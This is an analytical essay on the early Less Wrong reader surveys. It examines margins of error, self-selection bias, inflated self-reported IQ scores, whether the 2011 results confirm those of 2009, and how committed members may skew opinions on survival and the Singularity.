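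The usual margin of error does not account for self-selection. The question about survival to 2100, for example, had a mean answer of 73.1% and a standard deviation of 24.6 points. The standard error, which measures how far the mean of a random sample typically falls from the population mean, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. With 166 answers, it is 24.6 / √166, or about 1.9 points. Going roughly two standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 69% to 77%. If some of the 166 respondents skipped the question, the interval should be slightly wider.

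That interval covers the luck of the draw, but nobody drew these respondents at random. They chose to take part, which adds a separate error:

error = share of readers who did not answer × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

Suppose 500 readers saw the survey, and the 334 who ignored it would have put survival at 85% on average. The mean for all 500 would then be about 81%, eight points above the reported figure and well outside the interval. If the 334 had given the same average as the respondents, there would be no error. Neither the number of non-respondents nor their opinions are known, so the real error cannot be calculated.

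Increasing the sample to 1,090 answers would reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points, but the eight-point error would remain if the same kinds of people stayed away in the same proportions.

### The IQ scores

The IQ question is the clearest test of the sample, because its scores can be compared with the general population's. *Survey Results* reports scores from 120 to 180, with a mean of 145.9 and a median of 141.5. Yvain warned that people had reported their own scores and that IQ is notoriously hard to measure.

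On the usual IQ scale, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 141.5 is at about the 99.7th percentile. A commenter on *Survey Results* pointed this out and did not think any public blog was that elite.

Part of the explanation could be that people had taken tests with different scales. At least one respondent reported a test with a standard deviation of 24, on which 141.5 is just below the 96th percentile. Another commenter thought this was still too high for the median user, but almost plausible. However, this would explain the median only if most respondents had taken such a test. Salamon had seen similar scores in her own survey. Americans were no more or less likely than others to report scores above 140, which is evidence against differences in scoring between countries.

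Others suspected that people had exaggerated their IQ scores. One compared the scores to bodybuilders' lies on a forum about how much they can bench press. Someone objected that bodybuilders are less obsessed with the truth, but another reader replied that people who care about truth still exaggerate, or report the one internet test that gave them an unusually high score. Answers to a related question showed little sign of boasting, though. The 77 people who estimated the probability that their IQ was above the survey's median gave an average of 54%, close to the 50% that would be right for the group as a whole.

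Respondents could also have honestly reported scores that were wrong, since many IQ tests are unreliable above about 140. A tester had told one respondent that their result was in the inaccurate range above 150, and the respondent reported it only as a minimum.

The last explanation is selection within the sample. People with high scores are more likely to have taken a test, to remember the result and to report it. A reader who later cleaned up the public data listed 66 IQ scores for 2009, so about 60% of the 166 respondents gave no usable score. Of the scores listed, 29 end in a zero, compared with about seven if every final digit were equally common. Many people must have rounded their scores or only half remembered them.

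This many missing answers could raise the median a lot even if nobody lied. Suppose the 166 respondents had a mean IQ of 130 and a standard deviation of 13, and only the top 40% gave their scores. The median of the reported scores would be the 80th percentile of the whole group, which is about 141. The actual selection was less strict, since some people reported scores in the 120s, so selective reporting probably explains only part of the gap.

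Comments under *2011 Less Wrong Census Survey*, Yvain's call for responses to the next survey, show how this sorting works. One person left the IQ question blank because their last test was a while ago, and said they didn't expect to be in the top half anyway. Another predicted a high average and a low response rate, reasoning that professionals mostly test people who are either very bright or below average. The average that year was 140.

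Yvain defended the self-reported IQ scores in 2012 by asking for other test results. The self-reported scores averaged 138.7. Average scores on the SAT and ACT, the American college admission tests, corresponded to IQs of about 144 and 143, while respondents averaged 126 on an online IQ test. Yvain trusted the online test least, partly because respondents had complained that it behaved oddly, and concluded that the site's average IQ was somewhere in the 130s.

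The admission test scores are good evidence that respondents did not wildly exaggerate their IQs or report them on different scales, but they do not rule out selective reporting. Of the 1,195 respondents, 382 gave an IQ, 321 gave an SAT score on the older 1,600-point scale and 207 gave an ACT score. People with poor results could leave out all three. The 2009 respondents probably had IQs well above average, but their reported median of 141.5 is likely too high.

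The same thing can happen on any optional question, including the one about the year of the Singularity.

### Did the 2011 survey confirm the results?

Yvain noted that the sample had grown more than sixfold while most of the averages had moved by only one or two points. He took this as support for treating the averages as "a direct line to prevailing rationalist opinion" instead of the views of one random group. The table shows the mean probabilities from the first three surveys, in percent.

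| Claim | 2009 | 2011 | Change, 2009 to 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-worlds is more or less correct | 55.7 | 56.5 | +0.8 | 51.6 |
| Aliens exist in the universe | 70.3 | 69.4 | −0.9 | 74.2 |
| Aliens exist in our galaxy | 40.9 | 41.2 | +0.3 | 42.1 |
| Something supernatural exists | 4.1 | 5.4 | +1.3 | 5.9 |
| A creator God exists | 4.2 | 5.6 | +1.4 | 6.0 |
| Some revealed religion is true | 3.8 | 3.4 | −0.4 | 3.8 |
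| A person frozen today is revived | 22.3 | 21.1 | −1.2 | 18.5 |
| People now alive live to 1,000 | 29.2 | 23.6 | −5.6 | 25.1 |
| We live in a simulation | 16.9 | 19.0 | +2.1 | 25.1 |
| Humans are causing global warming | 69.4 | 70.7 | +1.3 | 79.1 |
| Humanity reaches 2100 without the catastrophe | 73.1 | 67.6 | −5.5 | 71.1 |

Nine of the eleven means moved by 2.1 points or less between 2009 and 2011, so the 2009 averages are unlikely to have been a fluke. At most 15% of the 2011 respondents could have taken the first survey, so the similarity was not just the same people repeating their answers.

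However, this agreement shows only that the result is repeatable, since both surveys may share the same bias. Both relied on volunteers from the same site, and many of the newcomers had arrived by similar routes. In 2011, 28% of respondents had been around since Overcoming Bias, and another 18% had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about rational thinking. One reader objected to Yvain's argument because the new members were not independent of the old ones, so an initial bias could easily persist.

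The fall in the survival estimate is larger than chance would normally produce. If the 2011 answers were about as spread out as those from 2009, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors. A difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time on a single question, and about 7% of the time on at least one of eleven independent questions.

The threshold of 90% killed was the same in both years, but the 2011 form may have confused people. One respondent pointed out that it labelled the question "p(xrisk)", the probability of an existential risk, while asking for the probability of avoiding one. People in a hurry could have given the wrong probability, but about one respondent in eight would have had to make this mistake to account for the whole fall.

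Some people also wrote probabilities as decimals, such as 0.8 for 80%, which would lower an average if Yvain counted them as percentages. But this should have lowered the global warming figure by nearly as much, and that figure rose. The survival estimate rose back to 71.1% in 2012, so the three surveys show no steady loss of confidence.

The question about living to 1,000 is harder to compare. Yvain's 2009 write-up describes it as the chance that drugs would let "the current generation" live that long. In 2011 he asked about "any person living at this moment", and a respondent complained that this could mean either a randomly chosen person or at least one person. The two readings could produce very different answers, so the fall of 5.6 points may not reflect a change of opinion.

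The makeup of the sample changed as well. Women rose from 3% to 8.4% of respondents, and non-white respondents from 6% to just under 10%. Among those who chose a political label, libertarians fell from 45% to 33% while socialists rose from 12% to 28%. Average daily time on the site fell from 31 minutes to 21.

Many averages barely moved despite these changes. This counts in Yvain's favor because it suggests that the averages did not depend on one exact mix of people. A changing mix can have small effects, or effects that cancel out. In 2011, for example, women gave living to 1,000 an average chance of 9.2%, and men gave it 24.7%. With that gap, the larger share of women would lower the overall average by less than one percentage point.

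### The effect of committed members

A volunteer sample could easily contain too many of the site's most committed readers. They visit more often, so they are more likely to see a call for responses, and they have more reason to care about the results. In 2011, a commenter offered upvotes to everyone who took the survey and posted to say so. Upvotes matter most to people with accounts, though the offer also drew in some longtime lurkers.

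The 2012 results are consistent with this. About three-quarters of the people who had written posts for the main section of the site had taken the previous survey, compared with about a quarter of those who only read. But some of the readers must have been too new to have taken it, so the gap does not directly measure willingness to answer.

The best evidence on how commitment relates to opinion is an analysis of 822 respondents that a commenter posted under *2011 Survey Results*. The commenter measured commitment using karma, reading and time in the community, and excluded people who answered none of the probability questions or used decimals instead of percentages.

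Members with stronger ties gave humanity lower odds of reaching 2100 and named unfriendly AI more often. They were also more likely to give a year for the Singularity, and they expected it earlier once the commenter had limited the effect of extreme dates. They reported higher IQs than other members but did not differ in age or gender.

All these differences were significant at the 1% level, a stricter standard than Yvain used for his 2009 correlations. With about 25 comparisons, chance would produce at least one false positive only about a quarter of the time. The three main findings also held when the commenter left out time in the community and used only karma and reading. But the commenter did not report effect sizes, so nobody can use the analysis to correct the 2009 averages.

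If committed members were over-represented in 2009, and if their opinions differed from other readers' in the same way as in 2011, then the survey's median date for the Singularity, 2067, was earlier than the whole readership would have given, and its average estimate of humanity's chance of survival was lower. This is an inference from the 2011 survey. Yvain's list of significant correlations for 2009 contains no link between time in the community and either answer, though a weak one would be easy to miss with 166 people.

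The change between the surveys offers a rough check on the effect of commitment. The 2011 respondents spent less time on the site, so they were probably less committed on average. If commitment affected the answers, they should have given a later date for the Singularity and better odds of survival. The date did move later, from 2067 to 2080, but the odds of survival got worse. Either commitment had too little effect on the survival answers to matter, or something else outweighed it.
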